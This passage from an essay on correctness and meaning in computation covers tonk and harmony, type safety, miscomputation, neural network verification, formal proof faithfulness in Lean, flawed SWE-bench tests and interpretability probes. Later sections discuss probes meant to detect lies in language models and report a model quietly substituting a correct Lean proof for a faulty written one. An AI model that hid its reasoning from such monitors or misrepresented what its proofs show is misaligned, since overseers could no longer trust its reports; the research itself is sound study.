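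Estrada-González and Romero-Rodríguez think Cook's either-or definition of validity is contrived, because either half alone would pick out the same inferences in a language without tonk. They offer a version with a single definition and no truth value "neither". In both versions, tonk does no harm to people who don't allow inferences to be chained freely, so Belnap's objection assumes that the old system allows free chaining.

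A defender of designation can accept Belnap's test and explain when it is reliable. Suppose the old rules are sound and complete, and the new rules are sound on some interpretation that leaves the meaning of the old vocabulary unchanged. Then any inference in the old vocabulary that the new rules yield is valid, so the old rules already yielded it. A connective that fails the test therefore has no such interpretation. This argument requires the old rules to be complete. The rules for ⊃ were incomplete by the truth table, which is why the test and the table gave different results for "not".

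### Harmony

Dag Prawitz and Michael Dummett wanted to judge a connective by its own rules, whatever else the system contained. They took up a remark by Gerhard Gentzen, who devised paired introduction and elimination rules in the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics*, Gentzen thought that introduction rules in effect define a symbol and that elimination rules only draw out consequences of the definition. Dummett called a proper fit between the two "harmony". Prawitz's version, the inversion principle, requires that anything obtained by an elimination rule is already available from the grounds for introducing the formula.

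Suppose a woman assumes that it is raining, derives that the street is wet, and concludes that if it is raining, the street is wet. She then sees rain and infers by modus ponens that the street is wet. She could have skipped the conditional by putting what she saw in place of the assumption in her original derivation. There is no such shortcut with tonk, because the grounds for A tonk B are a proof of A, which need not contain a proof of B.

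The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Prior's argument doesn't count against Gentzen's view. If A is the only ground for A tonk B, the right elimination rule leads back to A, and A tonk B just means A.

Elimination rules can also be too weak. Suppose "and" had its usual introduction rule, but its elimination rule let people infer only the first half. These rules would satisfy the inversion principle, although the second half would be lost. *Harmony in the Light of Computational Ludics* (2021) adds a recovery principle, so that elimination rules are exactly as informative as introduction rules. *Tableaux Rules for Theories of Definite Descriptions in Positive Free Logic* (2026) finds a fault of this kind in a set of rules for phrases such as "the king of France". Introducing a statement that a certain thing is the so-and-so requires the premise that the thing exists, but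 no elimination rule gives that premise back.

So Smith's claim was too strong, because a logician can call a processor that follows tonk's rules incoherent without any account of what its formulas designate.

### Can rules confer meaning?

Proof-theoretic semantics goes further and holds that the rules of inference for a logical word give it its meaning. Its supporters reply to Prior that only some rules can do this. *Bilateral Inversion Principles* (2022) argues that rules define a connective only if they are in harmony. The rules for tonk are not in harmony, and Prior gave it no other definition, so tonk is meaningless. The philosopher Robert Brandom coined the term "inferentialism" for the wider view that inferences establish the meaning of expressions.

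Smith objected that if meaning came from the rules, every system would be sound by definition. The requirement of harmony partly meets this objection, because some sets of rules fail it. A machine can also fail to follow the rules that give its symbols their meaning. *Support is Search* (2026) claims that proof-theoretic semantics has in effect been writing computational specifications for the logical words, which would let someone check a theorem prover against those rules rather than against a model.

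Most words aren't logical words, though. One approach, base-extension semantics, starts from a "base" of rules for simple sentences and defines validity relative to it. *A generalised and modular proof-theoretic semantics for sequent systems* (2026) extends it to a broad family of logics, and *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-theoretic Semantics* (2026) argues that bases replace models in giving formulas meaning.

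Suppose a base contains a rule that leads from "it is March" to "the month has 31 days". The conditional "if it is March, the month has 31 days" then holds relative to that base. If someone changes the rule to give 30 days, "if it is March, the month has 30 days" holds instead. Harmony gives no reason to prefer either base, because neither rule contains a connective. A defender of designation would say that the second base is wrong about March. An inferentialist could add rules about what people may assert after looking at a calendar, but calendars can have misprints, so she would also need rules for challenging and correcting what people read there. A defender of designation will then ask what those corrections are supposed to get right.

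Harmony, a test of whether rules fit together, doesn't help with Smith's complaint about Lisp either. It gives no reason to prefer his reading to the one on which numerals designate themselves, since the two are equally consistent. He could accept harmony as a partial standard, because it detects badly matched rules but not rules that are wrong about numbers or months.

### Programs that never get stuck

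Tonk has a counterpart in programming. *What are acceptable reductions?* (2023) writes tonk's rules in a notation where an expression of type A represents a proof of A. If t has type A, applying tonk introduction gives kt, of type A tonk B, and applying tonk elimination to that gives k′kt, of type B. Removing these two steps would leave t, but this would change the type from B to A, and the paper identifies no acceptable way to shorten the expression.

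Language designers often prove that nothing like this can happen when their programs run. Consider a small language with numerals, "true" and "false", and these rules about types:

- a numeral has type Number, and "true" and "false" have type Boolean;
- if a and b have type Number, then a + b has type Number and a < b has type Boolean;
- if c has type Boolean, and a and b both have type T, then "if c then a else b" has type T.

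An expression is well-typed if these rules give it a type. The processor works in steps. It replaces 2 + 3 with 5, 2 < 3 with "true", and "if true then a else b" with a. It has no step for "true + 1", so it gets stuck there. A language is type-safe if two theorems hold:

- Progress: a well-typed expression is either a finished value or something the processor can take a step on.
- Preservation: if an expression of type T takes a step, the result also has type T.

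By progress, a well-typed program is either finished or can take a step. By preservation, the result of that step is also well-typed, so progress applies to it too. A well-typed program therefore never gets stuck, though in a language with loops it might run forever.

Type safety rules out (2 < 3) + 1. The processor would turn it into "true + 1" and get stuck, but a type checker rejects the expression before it runs because 2 < 3 has type Boolean. The checker also rejects "if 2 < 3 then 5 else true + 1", even though that expression would have returned 5.

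Suppose a programmer wants the larger of 2 and 3 and writes "if 2 < 3 then 2 else 3". This program has type Number and never gets stuck, but it returns 2. Similarly, if someone changes the processor's addition table so that 2 + 3 gives 6, the progress and preservation theorems still hold, because preservation requires only that the result be a numeral. Smith's rule for 2-Lisp also requires the result to have the same designation as the original expression.

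Robin Milner coined the slogan that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". He proved it in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978) with a denotational semantics in which a faulty program denotes a special value called "wrong". In *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness* (1994), Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen avoided denotations and used only the steps of program execution. The usual proof by progress and preservation comes from theirs. Type safety is therefore a standard of correctness that doesn't require an account of what expressions designate.

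However, a designer still has to choose the types. EVAL turns '2 into 2. If she gives both expressions the type Number, this step preserves types and (+ 1 '2) is well-typed. If she gives '2 a separate type for numerals, EVAL violates preservation when it removes the quotation mark, and the behaviour Smith complains about becomes a failure of type safety. But the obvious reason for giving '2 and 2 different types is that they stand for different things. She might have another reason, such as wanting to catch programmers' slips, but the two theorems don't determine which types she should choose.

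Some languages allow more detailed types, such as "a number at least as large as both a and b". A checker for such a language could reject the programmer's attempt to find the larger number. A type like this is a formal specification, so someone has to check that it describes what people want. Smith had no reason to reject type safety as a partial standard, because 2-Lisp stops with a type error when it reaches (+ 1 '2).

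### Devices that fail at their function

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account in *Physical Computation* (2015) covers physical failures, such as melted wires, that a proof of type safety does not. He holds that a computing device is a mechanism whose function is to turn inputs into outputs by a rule that depends only on differences between physical states. The device miscomputes if it produces a different output from the one its function requires for a given input.

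Suppose a gate's function is to give a high voltage exactly when both inputs are high, but it gives a low voltage for two high inputs. An engineer can see that it is faulty without knowing whether high stands for 1, which would make it an AND gate, or for 0, which would make it an OR gate. Judging whether behaviour is correct in this sense doesn't require an account of designation.

She does need to know the gate's function. Piccinini explains a thing's function as its regular contribution to the goals of organisms, including the people who make or use a device. On this account, Kripke's observer, who had to decide which of a machine's events were breakdowns, could pick out those that keep the machine from making its contribution.

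Other philosophers count more kinds of error. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classify errors by the level at which they arise, from the specification down to the hardware, and argue that malfunction is only one type of miscomputation. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, summarise the classes. A shop's till could suffer from all of them:

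| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | People responsible for different levels misunderstand one another | The shop wants totals with tax, but the designer thinks it wants them without |
| Failure | Someone formulates a requirement wrongly or implements it badly | The method for adding up a bill leaves out the last item |
| Slip | The code contains an error of syntax or meaning | The programmer types the wrong variable name |
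| Operational malfunction | The hardware fails while the program runs | An overheated chip changes a digit |

Dewhurst replied in *Mechanistic miscomputation* that a mechanistic account shouldn't count design errors as miscomputations. On his view, a programmer's error can't make a mechanism miscompute if the mechanism works correctly in the physical sense. The till that leaves out the last item is then computing correctly, and the fault lies with its designer.

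In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) say that a thing dysfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and misfunctions when it may do that but also has unwanted effects. They argue that software, considered as a type rather than as a particular copy, can misfunction in a limited sense but can't dysfunction.

### Does function bring content back?

A defender of designation can object that people can't say what a till's function is without saying what its numerals stand for. Suppose the till gives 6 for 2 + 3. If an overheated chip changed the entry in its addition table, an engineer can find the fault by comparing the till with its design. But if the designer wrote 6 in the table by mistake, the till matches its design, and the engineer can call the entry wrong only by appealing to the till's function, which is to charge customers the right amount.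 The display helps with that only because its numerals stand for amounts of money.

A supporter of Piccinini could reply that the till's function is just to turn certain keystrokes into certain displays. An addition table and a rule for carrying would specify this without mentioning money. The owner's reasons for wanting those displays would explain why the till has that function but wouldn't be part of it. This reply works for checking a till against a given table, but here the designer got the table wrong, and the owner's reasons show the mistake.

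The objection is strong for tills, calculators and other machines whose output people read, but it doesn't apply to every device. The function of a gate that controls a two-key safe is to open the safe at the right times, and nobody has to read the gate's output. The owner could find a design error by trying the keys.

Buda and colleagues, working within the approach that Fresco and Primiero began, give the case for designation some support. In their summary, the top level is the intention of the system's architect, and each level below has to match the one above. The intention is "semantically loaded", so it already concerns what things mean. People may therefore have to consult an intention that has content to call something a mistake or a failure, whereas they can identify an operational malfunction just by comparing the hardware with its design. A defender of designation can accept the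 mechanistic account of malfunctions and still insist that many errors of design depend on designation.

Functions can also change as people find new uses for a device. Buda and colleagues describe Tatsuo Horiuchi, who began painting with Excel's drawing tools in 2000, and Onel de Guzman, who used macros the same year to write the ILOVEYOU virus. Neither use was in the specification, so the standard account treats both as misfunctions. Buda and colleagues propose counting an unforeseen use as a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly forbids it. Excel's developers later promoted Horiuchi's technique and improved the drawing tools, while new versions of the software blocked downloaded macros by default.

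A program that learns from examples doesn't fit the original classes, because nobody writes a functional specification for the model that training produces. Buda and colleagues therefore propose three other kinds of error. Errors of design come from the training data or the training process. Errors of prediction occur when the model's label differs from the true one. Errors of justification occur when the model gives a good answer for a bad reason, as when a classifier learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. To find an error of prediction, someone has to know what "wolf" stands for and look at the animal. It is harder to object to the classifier's use of snow on the basis of function alone, because the classifier often gave the right label and nobody had specified how it should choose one.

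## What can be verified about a trained network

Unlike the wolf classifier, some trained networks have inputs and outputs that stand for things people already measure, such as distances and speeds, so engineers can write a specification for these networks.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple function to the total. Training adjusts the weights using examples, so no programmer decides what the nodes between input and output stand for.

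### Advice for an aircraft

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The inputs describe the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder. The output is either advice to turn or "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course.

Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always gives the advice "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never gives it if the intruder is close and on a collision course. Before a program can check the first property, someone has to put numbers on "far enough". Suppose an engineer chooses these limits, in feet and feet per second:

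> If distance ≥ 50,000 and both speeds ≤ 500, then the advice is "clear of conflict".

Two aircraft flying straight at each other within these limits are at least 50 seconds from meeting. The engineer has to use her knowledge of aircraft to judge whether that is long enough.

The property covers far more situations than anyone could test one at a time. It refers to distance, speed and advice but to none of the nodes in between, so she can prove it without knowing what those nodes stand for. But the standard is only partial, because a network could satisfy both properties and still give bad advice at middle distances. As in Jackson and Zave's scheme, she also has to assume separately that the sensors report the true distance.

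### Bounds for two nodes

The nodes in these networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has one input, two ReLU nodes and one output:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), output = a − b

The output, a − b, always equals x. If x is −3, for example, a is 0 and b is 3, so the output is −3. If the minus sign were replaced with a plus, the network would return the absolute value of x.

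Suppose x stands for how many kilometres the intruder is to the right of the aircraft, with negative numbers for the left. The output a + b then stands for the sideways distance between them. An engineer wants to prove that if the intruder is at most 1 kilometre to the left and at most 2 to the right, the output never exceeds 2.5. She can work out a range for each number in turn:

1. x lies between −1 and 2.
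2. a therefore lies between 0 and 2.
3. −x lies between −2 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1.
4. a + b therefore lies between 0 and 3.

The upper bound of 3 is too loose to prove the property. It allows for a being 2 while b is 1, which can't happen, because a is positive only when the intruder is on the right and b only when it is on the left. Treating the two sides separately gives tighter bounds:

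| Intruder | x | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on the left | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| on the right | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 to 2 |

The output is at most 2 in both cases, so the property holds.

Larger networks take much more computation to verify. Each ReLU node has two cases, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 of these nodes, so splitting on every node could produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues extended a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities so that it splits on a node only when it has to. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

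None of the four steps uses the fact that x is a distance in kilometres. If x were a bank balance, the same steps would prove something about money. To make this a proof about aircraft, the engineer needs to interpret only x and the output. She could describe a as the distance to the right and b as the distance to the left, but the proof works without those descriptions.

### What robustness leaves out

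The inputs of an image classifier also stand for something measurable, the brightness at each point of the image. But to specify when a network should give the label "wolf", an engineer would have to say which patterns of brightness show wolves, and nobody knows how to write that down.

Researchers therefore often try to prove a different property, called local robustness, which means that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer. For a network f, an image x and a limit ε (epsilon), it requires that for every image x′:

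> if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x)

The first half means that no point of x′ differs in brightness from the same point of x by more than ε.

The formula only compares the network's answers with one another, so it doesn't depend on what "wolf" stands for. A classifier that answers "wolf" to every image is useless, but it is perfectly robust, because f(x′) and f(x) are both "wolf" for every image and every ε. Swapping the labels "wolf" and "dog" in a good classifier also leaves its robustness unchanged, although it now mislabels all the wolves and dogs it used to get right.

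A larger ε is not always better. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 1, every possible image is within ε of x, so only a classifier that always gives the same answer can pass. Someone has to decide how far an image can change before it shows something else.

Robustness can be defined using an image x that a person has labelled y, by requiring f(x′) = y for every image x′ within ε of x. A classifier that always answers "wolf" then fails on any picture labelled "dog". But a person still has to label the picture, and the proof covers only images within ε of it. A photograph of the same dog from the other side needs its own label and proof.

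### Checking the checkers

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of a yearly contest between verification programs. Thirteen programs took part. Each question consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A program tries either to prove that every input meeting the first condition gives an output meeting the second, or to find an input for which this fails. The questions still included ACAS Xu and much larger networks such as VGGNet-16, a sixteen-layer image classifier, though the programs could not necessarily answer every question about these networks.

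A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that shows it.

Checking such an input depends on which function the network's file represents. Many verification methods treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer running it rounds the results, like the calculator that gave 5.57 instead of 10. An input close to a boundary can therefore violate a property under one interpretation and satisfy it under the other. In earlier years, the organisers accepted inputs that missed the stated conditions by a small margin. Ladner and colleagues point out that two programs could then give contradictory answers and both count as correct.

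In 2026 the input had to meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers computed the output with one fixed version of the software. If that output missed its condition by at most 0.0001, the program still got its points, but the organisers didn't use the result to penalise programs that had claimed a proof. They call this a compromise because it makes borderline verdicts repeatable, though the verdicts still depend on the software.

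### Borrowing concepts from another network

Some researchers have tried to state what an image classifier's labels should mean. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) designed a language for writing specifications that use human concepts. In this language, an engineer might require that whenever the classifier answers "truck", the image matches "wheels" better than "ears". A classifier that called everything a truck would fail this requirement on pictures of dogs.

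Something still has to determine how well an image matches "wheels". Mangal and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, and built a map from a classifier's internal representations to CLIP's. They tried the method on a classifier trained on the image dataset RIVAL-10.

The specification expresses more than a robustness property does, but its "wheels" are whatever CLIP identifies as wheels. If CLIP identifies round windows as wheels, a classifier with the same fault can pass the check. Passing shows that the classifier agrees with CLIP, to the extent that the map between them is accurate. Someone still has to check CLIP against pictures of real wheels.

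### Guarantees for more general systems

A language model takes in text and produces text. People know what the words mean, but that knowledge doesn't give an engineer a condition she can check on strings of characters. A program can verify that an answer doesn't contain the word "arsenic", but it can't verify in the same way that the answer won't help a poisoner, because the same help can be worded in countless ways.

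In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of approaches that would bring proof to AI systems in general. These approaches combine a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that, if the model is right, the system meets the specification. They would require developers to demonstrate safety in this way above certain thresholds of risk or capability. They present the approaches as research directions that could plausibly succeed.

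The proposal is most convincing where people already measure what they care about. If an AI system controls the valves on a chemical tank, the specification can require the pressure to stay below 8 bar, and engineers can model how the valves affect it. For a system that gives medical advice, the specification would have to define harm mathematically, and the model would have to cover what patients do with the advice.

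A critic can object that writing those two documents is the hardest part, and that the proof would miss anything the model left out, as it would have at Thule, where the designers forgot to account for the moon. A supporter can answer that an explicit model at least lets other people look for omissions, and that a guarantee about the tank is worth having even if nobody can give one about the advice.

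### How far graders agree about a written specification

Developers describe what they want from a language model in ordinary English. OpenAI, for example, publishes a specification for its models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports tests of five OpenAI models against this specification, using scenarios in which the models had to trade one value off against another.

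Scenarios in which all five models frequently violated the specification were 5 to 13 times as common among those where the models' answers differed most. Examining these scenarios, the researchers found principles in the specification that directly conflict. If two principles conflict, any answer violates at least one of them, and retraining the model can't help.

In other scenarios, the models gave very different answers and all of them passed. The specification is too loose in those cases to show which answer its authors would prefer.

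The researchers also had three leading models grade whether answers complied with the specification. The grades agreed only moderately, partly because the models interpreted the specification's principles and wording differently. Suppose a specification requires a model to respect users' choices and protect them from harm, and a boxer asks for a diet that will get him down a weight class by Friday. One grader might accept a strict diet with a warning, while another might count it as a violation because it interprets "harm" to include risks that an adult has chosen to take.

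According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), conflicts and gaps in a specification leave annotators (the people who judge a model's answers) and training algorithms with substantial discretion over which answers to rank higher. Their choices help determine what the trained model does in cases the specification leaves open.

Agreement or disagreement between graders is limited evidence of whether a specification is clear, because one grader can misread a clear sentence and models trained on similar text can share a misreading. To tell an ambiguous principle from a careless grader, someone has to ask the people who wrote the principle what they meant, and those people may not have decided.

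### A checked proof of the wrong statement

Proof should work best in mathematics, because mathematicians define their terms exactly. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check step by step. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's definitions and axioms. Lean does not check whether that statement is the one the mathematician had in mind.

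*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a theorem from calculus, that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, is compact. Here are three attempts to state the theorem for a function f and a compact set K:

| Attempt | Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If K isn't empty, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | the theorem |
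| Missing condition | Some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | false if K is empty |
| Swapped order | For every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) | trivially true, with x = y |

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. Someone who tried to prove the second would fail and might notice the missing condition. The third is more dangerous because Lean also accepts its one-line proof. Woods had to avoid the same mistake in LUNAR.

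*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often several AI systems make such mistakes when translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. One system used GPT-5.2 with tools for searching Lean's library and reading Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations as well-formed, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers then examined all 67 translations that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed that 54 were wrong.

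One textbook statement translated into Lean says that a nonempty set of square matrices (square tables of numbers) closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged. Some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's main library, Mathlib, gives these an "inverse" of 0 so that the operation always has a result. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. The translation used the usual symbol for an inverse, which has a slightly different meaning in Mathlib.

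Error messages from Lean made this kind of mistake more common. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed translations, of which the judges accepted 45. With the error messages alone, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127. The number of faithful translations almost tripled, but the number that Lean accepted and the judges rejected rose from 9 to 76. The messages helped GPT-5.2 repair the form of a statement, but some of the repairs changed its meaning.

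Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's statements. It rejected 54 well-formed translations in all. Two other AI systems, one of them Opus 5.5, reviewed these rejections and classified only four as translation errors. Most of the others were the judge's mistakes.

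A worked example shows why this happens as translators improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones:

| Out of 1,000 translations | Unfaithful and rejected | Faithful and rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 unfaithful | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 10 unfaithful | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The evidence for the newer models is limited because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, the older system's failures do not show that faithful translation is unachievable.

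### The proof on the page and the proof in Lean

Even if a theorem's statement is faithful, the proof that Lean checks may differ from the one that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the argument into a Lean proof, it returned one that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who knew only that the Lean proof passed might conclude that the written proof was sound.

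According to *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), Lean can't detect whether a proof follows the original reasoning, because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal.

The same question arose over a much larger result. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, and released it both as a paper and as Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two don't match. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series.

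Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the paper's, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but mathematicians who want to use a lemma from the paper can't rely on the Lean check for it.

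OpenAI followed this in October 2026 with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, in some cases correcting the statement or its hypotheses, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

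In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. It also reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but was worried about the proofs that nobody had checked in Lean. Readers have to check the reasoning in those proofs themselves. When a proof has been checked in Lean, they can trust Lean with the reasoning, but they still have to compare the formal statement with the one in the manuscript.

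### Tests that reject correct code

Programmers check code with tests more often than with proofs, and a test can also miss what people intended. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the project's code. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen, and the model succeeds only if the new code passes all of them.

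OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% had seriously flawed tests or descriptions, although three experts had approved every task when OpenAI assembled the set in 2024. Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had struggled with, the rate for all 500 may be much lower. But even if the others were all sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the set, would be flawed.

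The flaws were mainly of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of solving the problem. For example, a user asked for a tool that draws diagrams of programs to also show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail.

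In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One task described a missing solution in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The original programmers had fixed that fault and two others together, and the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed because of the other two.

When such code failed the tests, the engineers could call it correct only by comparing it with the task description. A model could also pass the tests for the wrong reason. One task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI found signs that every leading model it tested had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training, and stopped reporting scores on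 the benchmark.

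## Assigning meanings to a network after training

The proofs about ACAS Xu covered the networks' inputs and outputs without assigning any meaning to the nodes in between. They can rule out certain bad advice, but they don't explain how a network chooses its advice. Interpretability researchers look inside trained networks to find out what the internal states stand for. If they succeeded, they would specify after training what those states designate, which nobody did beforehand, much as Clark gave Prolog's negation a meaning after the fact.

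### What a probe can read

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, which each layer revises. To build a probe, researchers run many sentences through the model and save the list from one layer for each sentence. They train a small classifier to recover some property of the sentence from the list alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and checks whether the total is above a threshold.

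Probes can be very accurate. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a model trained on records of Othello games. Probes recovered the state of the board from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%.

Being able to read a property off a state doesn't show that the state stands for that property. A rock in the sun gets warm, so someone who touches it can learn about the temperature, just as she could from a thermometer. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, which is whatever people can learn from a thing's causal history, from representation, which depends on what the thing is meant to represent. The rock carries only information, which on this definition is always true, so it can't misrepresent the temperature the way a faulty thermometer can.

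A powerful probe makes the problem worse. If every sentence leaves the model in a different state, a powerful enough probe could compute from the state whether the sentence has an even number of letters, though the model might never use that fact.

### Conditions for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property of the input:

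- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

In Harding's example, the language model BERT has to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. A probe might show that BERT's internal state for the word resembles its states for verbs. The researcher could then edit that state to resemble those for nouns, leaving everything else unchanged. If BERT then classified the sentence as grammatical, she would have evidence that it uses information about parts of speech and that the original state misrepresented "waltzes".

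*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion. It argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so a test for representation needn't include misrepresentation. That may be right if the aim is only to identify representations, but calling a state correct requires being able to say what would have made it incorrect, for the same reason that Smith's backyard device couldn't count as correct just by doing whatever it did.

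A representation of truth would be especially useful, because people could check whether a model treats as true what it tells them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what the probe reads is mostly right for statements that the model ought to know.
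- Coherence: the readings are logically consistent and don't change when someone rephrases a statement.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state in deciding what to write.

They illustrate use with a model that advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain rather than a newspaper or an apple. If researchers pushed the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that it had been using the state as a belief.

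Accuracy alone isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth, because researchers have to measure it on settled facts. In those cases, true statements also tend to be easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners. A probe that detected either of these properties could be just as accurate. Coherence doesn't reliably distinguish truth from them either, since what most Westerners believe may also be fairly consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein omit Harding's misrepresentation criterion because they think it is redundant here. A state that represents truth can already misrepresent by assigning a statement the wrong truth value.

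### Why "not" defeated the early truth probes

An experiment from the previous year shows how easily a probe can learn something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a published method for the language model LLaMA 30b. They trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on statements with "not", such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers of the model:

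| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements on a new subject | 81–83% right | 72–77% right |
| Negated statements, with no negations of either subject in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on the ordinary versions and on negations from the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The probes weren't simply ignoring "not", because a probe that did would be right about a negated statement only when it was wrong about the original, which was less than 20% of the time. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones.

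*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers an explanation. It describes two directions in a model's activity. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not", while the other reverses for negated statements. In a simplified model with one number for each direction, the values might be:

| Statement | General direction | Direction that reverses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
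| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The first two rows fit both directions equally well, so a probe trained only on them could use either. If it uses the second, it will get every negated statement wrong. If it adds the two, as in the last column, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones. Training on all four rows solves this because only the general direction fits them all. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, a classifier built on this idea distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

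*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) complicates this explanation. It found that at layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general one for about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more than the reversing one. So a probe on an early layer may be detecting a sentence's phrasing, before the model has computed whether the sentence is true.

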